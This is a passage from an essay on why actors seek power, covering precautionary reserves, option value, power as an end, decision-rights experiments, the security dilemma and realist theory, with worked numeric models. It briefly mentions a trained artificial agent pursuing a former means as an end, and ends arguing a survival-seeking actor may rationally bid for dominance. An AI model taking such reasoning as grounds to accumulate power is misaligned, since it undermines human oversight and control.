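A precautionary reserve can have a natural stopping point. Carroll and Kimball describe impatient households, which would run down their wealth if the future were certain. Such a household has a target level of wealth. Below the target, its fear of a bad year outweighs its impatience, so it saves. Above the target, it spends more than its income, and its wealth falls back. Without some form of impatience, its wealth could grow without limit.

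In the same framework, the effect of uncertain wages fades as wealth grows. The shipowner's $900 million could cover her household budget for three centuries, so it is hard to explain as insurance for that budget. Her fleet makes sense as a reserve only if she is protecting something much larger than her standard of living, such as the hospitals or the survival of the company.

### Keeping choices open

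So far the actor has had only one chance to buy. If it could buy any shortfall later at today's price, it would not need to hold anything in advance. Suppose that it can buy later, but at a higher price. It should then buy in advance until today's price equals the later price multiplied by the chance of running short. With a mean need of 100 and a spread of 10, this gives:

| Later price of a unit | Units to hold in advance |
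|---|---|
| 2 | 100 |
| 5 | 108 |
| 20 | 116 |
| None for sale, goal worth 1,000 | 127 |

If the price will only double, the actor holds no reserve. In the first three rows, the value of the goal doesn't affect the size of the reserve, as long as the goal is worth the later price. An actor that cares enormously about the goal should hold the same reserve as one that cares moderately, because either can buy more later to make up a shortfall. How much they care affects what they hold only when they might be unable to buy.

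Uncertainty about future goals mostly affects the kind of power an actor wants. Suppose that in ten years the shipowner will want either hospitals or reefs, with equal chances, and that either would be worth 1,000 to her. Arrangements that help with only one goal cost 100, while money and general goodwill that would help with either cost 130. Preparing for one goal gains her 400 on average, preparing for both separately gains 800, and the general-purpose power gains 870. Its advantage would be far greater if there were ten possible goals instead of two. An actor can therefore have a reason to want general-purpose power before knowing what it is for, and observers can easily mistake this for wanting power as an end in itself.

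Option value is a related idea. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 that the chance to learn more by waiting is an extra reason to put off an irreversible decision, such as developing a wilderness. The OECD defines this "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, examined how it relates to the option value that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck had identified in business investment. In both literatures, the value of waiting depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

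For example, suppose a port costs the shipowner 100 and she can't resell it. It will be worth 180 to her if the islands stay at peace and 40 if they don't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. If she buys now, she gains 10 on average. If she can wait a year to find out whether the peace lasts, she buys only if it does, and gains 80 half the time, or 40 on average. So waiting is worth 30 more to her than buying now.

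Here option value is a reason to acquire less power for now, since the port is a source of power. If a rival will buy the port unless she does, the reasoning reverses, because refusing is then the decision she can't undo. Keeping one's options open can therefore mean acquiring more power or less, depending on whether the purchase or the missed opportunity is harder to reverse.

### Guarantees and information

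A reserve is still a means, but an actor that holds one responds to things that an actor with a known need can ignore. Suppose a trustworthy ally promises to supply whatever an actor needs beyond 110 units. An actor that knows it needs exactly 100 buys 100 with or without the promise. An actor whose need is uncertain, with a mean of 100 and a spread of 20, and whose goal is worth 1,000, cuts its purchase from 149 to 110.

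Information has a similar effect. If a study could halve this actor's spread to 10, it would buy 127 units on average instead of 149, and the study would be worth up to about 26 to it. Learning the exact need before buying would be worth about 56. The actor that already knows its need would pay nothing for either. (A study can also bring bad news. If it raised the best estimate of the need to 130, the actor would buy 157.)

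The best evidence that guarantees reduce reserves comes from a natural experiment that Carroll and Kimball describe. Under communism, East German civil servants faced about as much income uncertainty as other East Germans. After the Berlin Wall fell, most people's incomes became much more uncertain, but civil servants received essentially risk-free jobs in the merged government. Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln found that most East Germans then began saving a much larger share of their income, while civil servants did not.

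People who don't mind risk may both choose risky jobs and save little, which is a problem for most studies of the subject but not for this experiment. In West Germany, where people had been free to choose jobs that suited their attitude to risk, civil servants and people in riskier jobs saved at similar rates.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Carroll and Samwick, in *How Important is Precautionary Saving?*, attributed 39 to 46 per cent of the wealth in a sample of American households to income uncertainty above that faced by the safest group. A study of Italian households put the precautionary part of wealth at only a few per cent. Carroll and Kimball doubted that real differences in behaviour could explain so wide a gap. These studies measure money, which is only one source of power.

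Guarantees between governments are also harder to trust than a civil servant's contract. If the ally's promise to cover everything beyond 110 units has a one in ten chance of failing, the actor in the model should hold about 124 units. How long the promise lasts may also matter. Wolfers noted that at Versailles Britain was ready to guarantee France's security in the short run, but the French expected the danger from Germany to become acute only after about ten years.

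## Power as an end in itself, and whether people pay for it

Suppose the hospitals are open, and an insurer that can't fail has promised to cover any loss the shipowner suffers. She no longer needs her fleet as a means or as a reserve, but she might still refuse to sell it because she likes running it. People who stress this motive can accept the other two. They claim that some of the desire for power would remain even if nobody needed power for anything, and that this part explains why some people never seem to have enough.

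### Morgenthau's lust for power

Hans Morgenthau made the most forceful case for this view in *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946). He thought people come into conflict for two reasons. One is ordinary selfishness, as when two people want the same house. The other is the desire to dominate, which he called the *animus dominandi*. Selfish people want things like food, shelter and money, which have some relation to what a person needs to live. The desire for power instead concerns a person's "position among his fellows once his survival has been secured".

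Morgenthau concluded that the will to power, unlike selfishness, has no limits. A person can have enough to eat, but his position can always improve while anyone is above or beside him. He would be satisfied only when he dominated everyone else, and by then he would be like God. Russell had similarly written eight years earlier that only God can have complete bliss, since other kingdoms limit every earthly kingdom and death cuts earthly power short.

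This motive differs from the one Hobbes gave his man of modest tastes, who seeks more power only to keep what he has. *Pouvoir, Puissance, and Politics* (Rösch, 2014) reports that Morgenthau publicly rejected the comparison with Hobbes in a letter to the journal *International Affairs*. Rösch traces Morgenthau's idea to an unpublished manuscript of 1930, which distinguishes a drive for self-preservation from a drive to prove oneself. The drive for self-preservation comes from a lack of something, as hunger does, while the drive to prove oneself comes from a surplus of energy. People express the latter in games, art, science, love and anything else where they try to show what they can do. It becomes political only when its object is other people, so a poet who struggles to master words is seeking power in Morgenthau's sense without entering politics.

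The manuscript gives a second reason to think that the desire has no limit. People can direct the drive to prove themselves at any object, and there are always more objects. Morgenthau's examples were Don Juan, Icarus and Faust, and at one time also Alexander the Great and Napoleon, all of whom failed. He thought that the drive could even endanger the lives of the people who have it, which we would not expect of anyone who wanted power as a reserve.

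Rösch mainly argues that Morgenthau had two concepts of power. *Pouvoir* is the ability to dominate others, which Morgenthau thought prevailed in an age of nation-states. *Puissance*, the kind he hoped for, is the will and ability of people to act together for a common good. On this reading, the lust for domination is only one form of the drive to prove oneself. Morgenthau blamed modern ideologies, nationalism above all, for leaving people few other outlets for this drive, so that many satisfied it with a share in their state's power. If so, how much domination people want depends partly on the society they live in.

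Rösch relies heavily on the manuscripts and on Morgenthau's early European writings, and acknowledges that Morgenthau defined power carelessly in English. It is understandable that Waltz and others who read only the English books missed the distinction.

On either reading, Morgenthau's argument shows at most that the desire for power can never be completely satisfied. A person can remain unsatisfied and still stop seeking more, as with the insatiable desires Russell described.

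### How a means becomes an end

Morgenthau located the desire for power in human nature. John Stuart Mill had a less mysterious explanation, that people can come to want a means for its own sake. In chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he gave the example of money, which is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles" because its whole worth lies in what it will buy. Yet he observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and can keep growing while the desires it once served fall away.

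He thought that much the same happens with power and fame. Unlike money, these seem to bring some immediate pleasure, but they attract us most because they help us so much in getting other things. Because we keep finding power useful, we come to associate it with everything we want, and in some people the resulting desire for power becomes stronger than any other.

If Mill is right, power is a likely candidate to become an end because it is such a good means. It helps with nearly everything, so people have more chances to associate it with the ends it serves than they would with a tool that helps with only one task.

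The psychologist Gordon Allport named this kind of change in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). One of his examples was a sailor who came to love the sea while earning his living on it. Now a wealthy banker, he has no need to sail but longs for the sea as much as ever. Allport argued that such a motive no longer depends on the one it grew out of, so we can't explain the banker's longing now by his old need for wages. The shipowner may be similar. At thirty she needed to know about port fees before they changed because one bad surprise could have bankrupted her, but at seventy she just likes the telephone calls.

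Functional autonomy doesn't tell us which means will become ends. Most people who carry an umbrella through ten wet winters don't come to value umbrellas for their own sake. The idea is easy to apply afterwards to a miser, a manager who keeps enlarging a firm, or a trained artificial agent that still pursues a former means, but such cases are hard to predict.

It also doesn't show how strong the new desire will be or whether it will fade as the person gets more, and both matter a great deal.

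### Adding a taste for power to the model

In the last section, an actor with an all-or-nothing goal worth 1,000 needed 100 units of power on average, with a spread of 10. Each unit cost 1, and the actor bought 127. Suppose now that it also likes having power, and let $t(P)$ be the pleasure it gets from the next unit when it already has $P$, measured in the same currency. It should keep buying until

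$$\frac{1000}{10\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(P-100)^2/200} + t(P) = 1.$$

The first term, what the next unit of power is worth to the goal, is the same as before. A constant taste for power works like a discount: an actor that gets 0.5 of pleasure from every unit behaves as if each unit cost 0.5 instead of 1.

| Pleasure from the next unit | Units bought |
|---|---|
| None | 127 |
| 0.5, however much it has | 130 |
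| 0.9, however much it has | 135 |
| 0.99, however much it has | 141 |
| 1.01, however much it has | no stopping point |
| 50/P | 129 |
| 500/P | 500 |

An actor whose enjoyment of each unit of power is worth half the unit's price seeks only 3 more units than one who doesn't enjoy power for its own sake. By the time the actor has 127 units, it is nearly certain to reach its goal, so further units are worth little apart from the enjoyment, which covers only half their price. Even enjoyment worth 99% of the price adds only 14 units.

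An actor whose taste for power is even slightly above the price has no stopping point. Actors with tastes of 0.99 and 1.01 have almost the same character, but when a unit costs 1, the first stops at 141 and the second never stops. The second actor's lack of a limit also depends on the price, since it too would stop at 141 if a unit cost 1.02.

The taste for power may instead fade as the actor gains more. With a taste of $500/P$, the hundredth unit brings pleasure worth 5 and the five-hundredth brings pleasure worth 1, which is what it costs. This actor ends up with almost four times as much power as one without the taste, but does eventually stop. So an actor can value power for itself and still want only a limited amount, provided the pleasure of having more eventually falls below the price.

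Morgenthau might reply that these actors enjoy having power, whereas his wanted to be above other people. Suppose, then, that the actor's pleasure depends on its share of all the power there is, so that having all of it would be worth 1,000 and having half would be worth 500. Others have 100 units between them. The actor now stops at about 216 units, or 68% of the total. It would like the remaining 32% too, but each further unit raises its share by less than the last. (This assumes that the others don't buy more in response.)

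A mild taste for power has its largest effect on actors that would otherwise seek none. The last section's actor with a goal worth 130 and a spread of 20 acquired no power. With a taste for power worth 0.5 a unit, it acquires about 136 units. So a modest liking for power might add little to the ambition of people who already have a great cause, but quite a lot to that of people whose cause is only just worth the trouble.

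A taste for power is not always enough to make an actor buy it. If the goal that power served disappears, an actor that values each unit at 0.5 for its own sake will buy none at a price of 1, while an actor that values one more unit at $500/P$, where $P$ is the power it already holds, will still buy 500.

### What people will pay to decide

It is hard to tell from people's careers whether they want power for its own sake, because power nearly always brings other benefits, such as money, safety or a pleasant office. Experimenters have tried to remove those benefits.

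In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) paired participants as principals and agents. Both could work to find out which of several projects would pay best, and the principal could keep the right to choose the project or hand it to the agent. Principals tended to keep it even when they would have earned more by giving it up. They may have liked having authority, but they may also have disliked risk or doubted that the agent would work hard enough.

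Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found a way around this problem in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. Students in Zurich, acting as principals, stated the minimum effort they would require from an agent before handing over the decision. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a principal has a 50 per cent chance of winning a prize if she keeps control, and will delegate only if doing so gives her at least a 60 per cent chance. She is then indifferent between a 50 per cent chance with control and a 60 per cent chance without it.

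Later in the experiment, the same principals saw the same chances as plain lotteries, with no decision attached, and said how much each was worth to them. If control had no value in itself, they would have valued the lottery from keeping control and the lottery from delegating equally. On average they valued the one from delegating about 17 per cent more, so this is roughly how much they had been giving up to stay in control. The method allows for dislike of risk, because each person's attitude to risk affects how they value both lotteries. The value of control was also larger when more money was at stake.

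But the principal's own earnings depended on the decision, so the experiment can't show that she enjoyed having power over the agent. She may just have disliked letting someone else control her earnings.

Neri and Rommeswinkel, in *Decision Rights*, tested these possibilities separately in a laboratory experiment. They distinguished freedom (making one's own choices), power (having a say in what happens to others) and interference (others having a say in what happens to oneself). Dislike of interference explained participants' behaviour best. Most valued the right to decide because they didn't want anyone else to have it, not because they enjoyed freedom or power. An earlier version, *Freedom, Power and Interference*, reached much the same conclusion.

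Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan that separated the motives differently, into desires for independence from others, power and self-reliance. Participants in both countries valued control for itself, and self-reliance was the only significant motive in either. This is slightly at odds with the dislike of interference that Neri and Rommeswinkel found, which sounds a lot like a wish to be independent of others. But both teams found that power over others mattered little.

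Psychologists have found something similar with other methods. *To Have Control Over or to Be Free From Others?* (Lammers, Stoker, Rink and Galinsky, 2016) reports nine studies, mostly using questionnaires and imagined jobs. People who experienced power as autonomy wanted more of it, while those who experienced it as influence over others did not. People's desire for power subsided when they gained autonomy, but not when they gained influence.

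### Power over other people

These results might seem to refute the idea that people value power for itself. They don't, for two reasons.

Autonomy is itself a kind of power in the broad sense, and resembles what William Fox called the power not to be coerced. A person who wants autonomy for its own sake therefore wants power as an end, though a much less alarming kind than Morgenthau had in mind. She can probably also have enough of it. Once nobody interferes with her, she can't have any more non-interference, and the result that autonomy satisfied the desire for power is what we would expect if the desire for autonomy fades as it is met. Influence over others has no such obvious limit, since there are always more people to influence.

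The other reason is that a person can have both a strong dislike of interference and a weaker taste for power over others, and the dislike can mask the taste whenever the person's own earnings are at stake. To detect the taste for power, an experimenter has to remove the dislike of interference as a motive.

In *Preferences for power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) used an experiment called the Power Game to test whether people value power for its own sake. A substantial fraction of participants accepted lower payoffs in exchange for more power over other people's outcomes, although this power brought them no benefit. Pikulina and Tergiman argued that generosity, spite, confusion and a wish to send signals could not explain this. Participants valued power more when they determined other people's outcomes directly, and its value to them also depended on how much discretion they had.

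All of these participants had some influence over others from the start, so the experiment shows a preference for more power over less. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) tested whether people will pay to have such power at all. It used a new design rather than replicating an earlier one, but it is the largest test so far and the easiest to interpret.

Each participant first made ten choices about how to divide points between two strangers. One option always gave each stranger 2,000 points. The second option gave one stranger 3,000 points and the other an amount that a computer adjusted from round to round until the participant liked both options equally. For example, a participant might have no preference between 2,000 each and a split of 3,000 and 1,500.

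The participant then saw the same two divisions again, with two new strangers, and could either choose one herself or let another person choose. The price of choosing varied from round to round, and some participants received a bonus for choosing instead of paying. The decision did not otherwise affect the participant's earnings. She liked both divisions equally, so she had no reason to care which one the other person picked, and the choice was private, so she could not impress anybody by making it. If she paid to choose, she presumably valued choosing itself.

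Gomez-Martinez and Herz recruited 1,800 people online, 300 each from the United States, Britain, Germany, Poland, Portugal and Mexico. They could not find a point of indifference for 286 of them and left them out. The others behaved as follows:

| Group | Share of the 1,514 | Average amount | In British money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to choose | 41.4% | 163.5 points | 14p |
| Paid nothing either way | 39.8% | 0 | 0 |
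| Paid to avoid choosing | 18.8% | 93.9 points | 8p |

Participants had 2,000 points to spend, and those who paid to choose gave up about 8 per cent of their points. The average payment across all participants was 49.9 points, or about 4p.

Some people chose inconsistently in the first stage, so the computer may have miscalculated which divisions they liked equally. They might then have paid just to get the division they preferred. When Gomez-Martinez and Herz looked only at the 1,005 people whose choices were perfectly consistent, the average fell from 49.9 points to 43.9 and the share who paid nothing either way rose to 45 per cent. So mistakes may explain a little of the result, but not most of it.

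Boredom is harder to rule out. Some participants may have paid a few pence because choosing was more interesting than letting a stranger choose, and would have paid just as readily to choose between two wallpapers. A control group that paid to make an equally trivial choice that affected no one would help settle this.

Nearly a fifth of the participants paid to avoid having power. Any theory that says everyone craves power has to explain these people, as well as the two-fifths who wouldn't pay either to have power or to avoid it. Those who paid to avoid it may have felt uneasy about deciding how much a stranger earned, or may not have wanted responsibility for an unequal split. In the model, their $t(P)$ is negative, and they would hold a smaller reserve than an actor that cares only about its goal.

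Those who paid more to choose put less weight on equality when they divided the points. They were more favourable to army rule and to strong leaders who don't have to bother with parliament and elections, and less favourable to democracy. They also scored higher on a social dominance questionnaire, which measures how much a person favours hierarchy between groups. Women and men did not differ in how much they paid. The average payment in Mexico was more than three times that in the United States, which suggests that upbringing or culture affects how much people pay, although online volunteers may not represent either country.

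These correlations are one reason to think the payments reflect more than boredom, since a bored participant has no particular reason to approve of army rule. But we can't tell from them whether people admire strong leaders because they enjoy power, or came to enjoy power because they grew up admiring such leaders.

### The power motive in leaders

Psychologists were measuring the desire for power long before economists began testing whether people would pay for it. David McClelland and his student David Winter didn't trust people to report their own motives accurately, so they showed them ambiguous pictures and asked them to write a short story about each. Trained coders counted the passages in which characters tried to influence, impress or control other people. Winter set out the scoring system in *The Power Motive* (1973).

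McClelland and Richard Boyatzis (1982), in *Leadership Motive Pattern and Long-Term Success in Management*, compared stories that 237 managers had written on joining the American telephone company AT&T with how far those managers had risen up to sixteen years later. Among managers in non-technical jobs, those who rose furthest tended to have at least a moderate power motive, less concern with being liked, and a good deal of self-restraint, which the coders measured by counting how often a manager used the word "not". This fits McClelland's view that a desire for power can serve an organisation if the person who has it controls it. Because success was associated with all three traits together, the study doesn't show that a stronger desire for power always helps.

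Presidents rarely agree to take the picture-story test of motives, so Winter scored their inaugural addresses for power imagery instead. In a 1987 study, he found that American presidents who used more of this imagery were more likely to lead the country into war, and that historians tended to rate them more highly.

This approach is ingenious but has obvious problems. Presidents employ speechwriters, so their speeches may not reveal their own motives. There have been only a few dozen presidents, so a handful of them can produce a correlation or remove one. And a president who takes office during an international crisis will talk about strength and be more likely to end up in a war, whether or not he enjoys power.

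The measure is more consistent between coders than over time. Two trained coders who read the same story usually agree closely, with correlations of about 0.85 or more. In a 2007 review, Oliver Schultheiss and Joyce Pang put the correlation between the same person's scores on different occasions at about 0.6 after a week and below 0.4 after a year. Even a correlation of 0.4 would mean that this year's score accounts for only 16 per cent of the variation in next year's.

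Scores vary from one test to the next partly because people asked for a second story assume it should differ from the first. In 1977 Winter and Abigail Stewart told people not to worry about repeating themselves, and got considerably steadier scores. Even so, the measure is better suited to comparing groups than to judging an individual, and a single speech is weak evidence of what a president wanted.

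Questionnaires give more consistent results than stories but seem to measure something else, since people's answers barely correlate with the stories they write. Gomez-Martinez and Herz gave their participants a power-motive questionnaire based on McClelland's work. Those who had paid to choose for strangers scored higher on it than the rest, but not significantly higher on a scale measuring the desire to control events in one's own life. This supports the distinction between power over others and autonomy.

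None of these measures isolates power as an end in itself. As Gomez-Martinez and Herz point out, several items in the questionnaire are about status and prestige, which people can want as a means to other things. The stories have the same problem. A character who persuades a crowd might enjoy persuading people, or he might be trying to get a flood wall built.

### From a few pence to a shipping empire

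The experiments make it plausible that some people value power over others even when it brings them nothing else. It is much less clear how far their results apply to people who have spent their lives seeking power.

Participants in Gomez-Martinez and Herz's experiment could pay at most 500 points, about 42p, a sum people spend on whims. If the average of 8 per cent among those who paid held for larger fortunes, the shipowner would give about $74 million of her $900 million to settle one small matter between strangers, which is absurd. If the sum instead stayed at 14p, her taste for power would be too weak to affect any of her decisions. The experiment doesn't show which assumption is closer to the truth. Bartling and colleagues found that people gave up more for control when the stakes were higher, but even the highest stakes were modest, and the principals were protecting their own earnings.

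Laboratory experiments may also leave out much of what people enjoy about power. *Allure of Power* separates the appeal of distributing money, of having discretion and of recognition. The shipowner likes having port authorities telephone her, which is largely recognition. Gomez-Martinez and Herz excluded recognition on purpose because they wanted to measure power without the benefits that come with it. That was right for their question, but using their result to estimate how much rulers enjoy ruling will probably give too low a figure.

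Another difficulty is that powerful people are not a random sample. Russell thought that a leader is unlikely to succeed unless he enjoys his power over his followers. If he was right, people with a strong taste for power will be more common at the top than among online volunteers, so the 41 per cent of volunteers who paid to choose is a poor guide to the proportion among cabinet ministers. People who would pay to avoid choosing, as 19 per cent of the volunteers did, are presumably rarer among ministers.

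We would most like to know how the taste for power changes as a person gets more of it. In the model, this determines whether an actor stops at 130 units, at 500 or not at all. The experiments measure what people will pay for the right to make one small decision, or for somewhat more influence than they had. An actor with a constant taste and one with a fading taste might pay the same for that first decision, then behave very differently once they had a thousand more. Selling the same people the right to make a tenth decision and then a hundredth would help show whether they pay less as their power grows.

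## When rivals respond: does more power bring more safety?

Suppose the shipowner takes no pleasure in power and only wants her company to survive. She sets aside $100 million in case a rival line starts a price war. The rival's owner hears about the money and sees that she could also use it to attack him, so he borrows $50 million to protect himself. She now faces a rival with more money to spend, and $100 million no longer looks like enough.

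The earlier model of reserves left out how rivals respond. If they do respond, an actor that seeks power to be safer can end up less safe, and two actors that want only safety may both end up with far more power than either would have sought alone.

The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in a 1950 article. He argued that groups with no higher authority to protect them acquire power because they fear attack. This makes their neighbours less secure, so the neighbours prepare for the worst. Herz thought uncertainty about the neighbours' intentions was enough to start the competition, whether people are peaceful or aggressive by nature. Morgenthau, by contrast, attributed the endless struggle for power to a human lust for domination.

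*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that the problem hardly arises in ordinary life, where people can bar their windows and avoid dark streets without alarming anyone except criminals. States find it harder to protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off other countries' trade. Before the First World War the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas a superior British fleet would not help Britain reach Berlin. He was right that it would not, but the Germans knew that in any quarrel Britain could seize their colonies and their trade.

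### How a response multiplies the need

Suppose an actor would need 100 units of power to be safe if nobody reacted to it, and each unit it holds raises its own need by $r$. With $P$ units it needs $100 + rP$. It is safe once it has as much as it needs, which happens when

$$P = \frac{100}{1-r}.$$

If $r$ is 0.5, the actor buys 100 units and then needs 150. It buys 50 more and then needs 175. Each step is half as large as the one before, so the total approaches 200.

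| Rise in the need per unit held (r) | Power needed to be safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.8 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 |
| 0.95 | 2,000 |
| 1 | no amount is enough |

At $r = 1$ the actor stays 100 units short however much power it gains. At $r = 1.1$ its shortfall grows as it gains power, from 100 units when it has none to 200 when it has 1,000.

Small mistakes about $r$ are therefore expensive. An actor that thinks $r$ is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 will buy 200 units and then find that it needs 280. It may not realize that its own purchases caused the shortfall. Jervis observed that when a government is sure everyone knows its arms are defensive, it will take any reaction to them as proof of aggression and arm itself further in response.

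The response also means that the actor must buy more units to be safe. At $r = 0.9$, each unit it buys brings it only a tenth of a unit closer to safety. If safety is all-or-nothing and worth 300 to the actor, and each unit costs 1, the actor should buy 200 units at $r = 0.5$ and none at $r = 0.9$.

At $r = 1$ or above, an actor that wants only safety and understands its situation should stop buying arms and try something else, such as negotiating a treaty or convincing its rivals that it is harmless. An actor that doesn't understand its situation may never stop. Jervis thought that statesmen who see money as the only cost of arms will believe they can "play it safe" by getting more whenever they are in doubt.

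Even if no rival responds, a state can come to need more power because it has acquired new things to protect, the process Wolfers described. Arthur Balfour, British prime minister from 1902 to 1905, complained that every five years or so he found a new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways were getting further and further from India.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

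We can split $r$ into two factors. Suppose the rival adds $a$ units for each unit the actor adds, and each of the rival's units raises the actor's need by $b$ units. Then $r = ab$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.5, $r$ is 0.25 and the actor needs about 133 units. If both are 0.9, $r$ is 0.81 and it needs about 526. If both are 1.1, $r$ is 1.21 and no amount is enough.

Jervis identified two conditions that decide how severe the dilemma is, and they correspond roughly to these two numbers.

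One is whether attack or defence has the advantage. He asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. If it can spend less, $b$ is below 1. A rival in the same position can also restore its safety cheaply, so each reaction is smaller than the one that provoked it and the buildup levels off. If attack has the advantage, reactions grow, and states also have a reason to strike first in a crisis.

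The other condition is whether forces for attack look different from forces for defence. A rival has little reason to respond to a line of forts with fixed guns, because they can't be used to invade. An actor that can protect itself with forts alone has an $a$ near zero, so its need stays near 100.

Jervis combined the two conditions into four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
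|---|---|---|
| Forces for attack and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous: even satisfied states behave like aggressors | There is a dilemma, but states may all be able to feel safe enough |
| They look different | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Doubly stable |

He thought most periods of history came closest to the top right cell. Attacking is usually harder than defending, but forts usually come with armies that could also attack.

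Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can matter as much as which one actually does. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded European governments that attack had the advantage, so before 1914 they armed fast, sought permanent allies and planned to strike first. In the war that followed, trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. Jervis remarked that if governments had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches rather than for the enemy's territory. Between the wars, Britain and France expected defence to dominate again and armed more slowly. This would have worked well if Germany had been content with its borders, but Germany wanted more territory.

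Offensive and defensive forces are often hard to tell apart. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive because they have to wait for the enemy's planes. Forts can also free an army to fight elsewhere. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once Germany had fortified its western border, the countries of Central Europe would see that France could not come to their aid and would change their policies.

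Jervis's best example of a clear difference between offensive and defensive weapons was missiles on submarines. Land-based missiles can destroy each other, so each side has to worry when the other builds more. Submarine missiles are of little use for finding and sinking other submarines, so each side could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. He acknowledged that this stops working if leaders believe that more missiles win political disputes.

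Not every neighbour responds in kind. After Hitler came to power, Britain and France each felt safer when the other rearmed, so each had a negative $r$ with respect to the other. An actor whose $r$ is –0.25 needs only 80 units.

### Enough, or as much as possible

Waltz and John Mearsheimer both assumed that states want above all to survive, but reached nearly opposite conclusions about how much power states should seek.

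Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that the first concern of states is to keep their position rather than to gain as much power as they can. A state that is too weak invites attack, while one that is too strong prompts others to arm and join forces against it, which realists call balancing. His argument assumes that other states will notice a growing power and combine against it in time, and that a state can roughly judge how much power is enough. Later writers who share this view are known as defensive realists. One of them, Robert Art, thought that "most states most of the time" are fairly secure. If he was right, states usually need only modest power to be safe.

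Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argued in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that a great power should gain as much power relative to its rivals as it can. He assumed that no authority stands above states, that great powers all have some ability to attack each other, that none can be certain what the others intend, that survival is their main goal, and that they act rationally, so his argument does not depend on states enjoying power.

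Mearsheimer argued that even if a state knew how much power it needed today, it could hardly know how much it would need in twenty years, when a friendly neighbour might have a hostile government and twice the army. The safest course, in his view, is to become so strong that the state no longer has to estimate how much power is enough. He thought this was possible only within a region, because armies have great difficulty conquering across oceans. He also thought that balancing is often slow, since each threatened state hopes that another will do the fighting. He cited a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, of which the side that started the war won 39.

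So Waltz and Mearsheimer disagree mostly about facts. Waltz thinks $r$ becomes dangerously high once a state is strong enough to frighten the others. Mearsheimer thinks $r$ is often low enough for an ambitious state to get ahead, and that a state far enough ahead can stop worrying about $r$.

In *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, Fiammenghi (2011) noted that offensive realists struggle to explain why states sometimes pass up a chance to gain power, and defensive realists struggle to explain why states expand when nobody is pressing them. Both then turn to domestic politics for an explanation. Offensive realists also ask why security dilemmas ever occur if states know that gaining power is self-defeating. A defensive realist can reply that states often don't know this, as in 1914.

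### The security curve

Fiammenghi argued that both sides are right, but about states at different levels of power. He defined power as a state's share of the capabilities in the system (realists' term for the states that have to reckon with one another) and security as its probability of survival. As a state's share grows, its security rises, then falls, then rises again.

A weak state becomes safer as it grows stronger, because it makes a more useful ally and its enemies don't yet find it threatening enough to organise against.

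As a state gains power, at some point its allies are safe from their enemies and start to worry about the state that protects them, and some leave. Neutral states ask what will happen to them if one side wins outright, and some join the opposition. Past the "security threshold", what the state gains from more power no longer makes up for the friends it loses and the enemies it makes.

If it keeps growing anyway, it may become so strong that no coalition could beat it. Resisting is then pointless, so the others make terms. Fiammenghi called this point the "absolute security threshold".

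A small change to the response model produces the same shape. Suppose an actor initially needs 100 units and rivals ignore its first 120. For each unit beyond 120, they add 1.5 units to the forces against it, partly by winning over its allies, until they have added 300, which is all they have.

| Power held | Added by rivals | Power held minus power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | –50 |
| 120 | 0 | +20 |
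| 200 | 120 | –20 |
| 320 | 300 | –80 |
| 400 | 300 | 0 |
| 500 | 300 | +100 |

An actor with 50 units should get more. One with 120 has a small surplus and should be wary of getting more, since another 200 units would leave it 80 short of safety. One with 390 is still in danger but needs only 10 more to be safe. All three want the same thing, so if one stopped seeking power and another took all it could, an observer would be wrong to conclude that only the second loved power.

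(These numbers count units, whereas Fiammenghi counted shares, so a state on his curve has grown stronger even after allowing for its rivals' own arms programmes. The danger in his account comes mainly from allies and neutrals changing sides.)

To estimate the thresholds, Fiammenghi drew on Jack Levy and William Thompson's study of Europe from 1495 to 1999, which found that the other great powers tended to combine against a land power once it held about a third of the system's military resources. In theory the absolute threshold should be 50 per cent, the point at which one state equals all the others together. Fiammenghi put it at about 45 per cent because coalitions waste some of their strength on arguing and coordinating. If he is right, the dangerous range runs from about a third to 45 per cent, a width of only about 12 percentage points.

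### When safety recommends a dash for dominance

An actor at the security threshold can stay there or try to cross the dangerous stretch. Suppose, with invented figures, that staying gives it a 90 per cent chance of surviving each decade, while trying for dominance gives it a 60 per cent chance of surviving the first decade and a 99 per cent chance for each decade after that.

Staying is clearly better over one decade and slightly better over five, with a 59 per cent chance of survival against 58 per cent for making the dash. Over ten decades, the chance is 35 per cent for staying and 55 per cent for making the dash.

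A reckless bid for dominance may therefore be the work of an actor that cares only about surviving but looks a long way ahead. Fiammenghi gave a similar reason for thinking such a bid can be rational. Staying near the threshold is always precarious, he wrote, because new powers can arise and old ones can recover. (The philosopher Christian Tarsney has argued that the usefulness of power tells us most about agents with a good chance of getting nearly all of it.)

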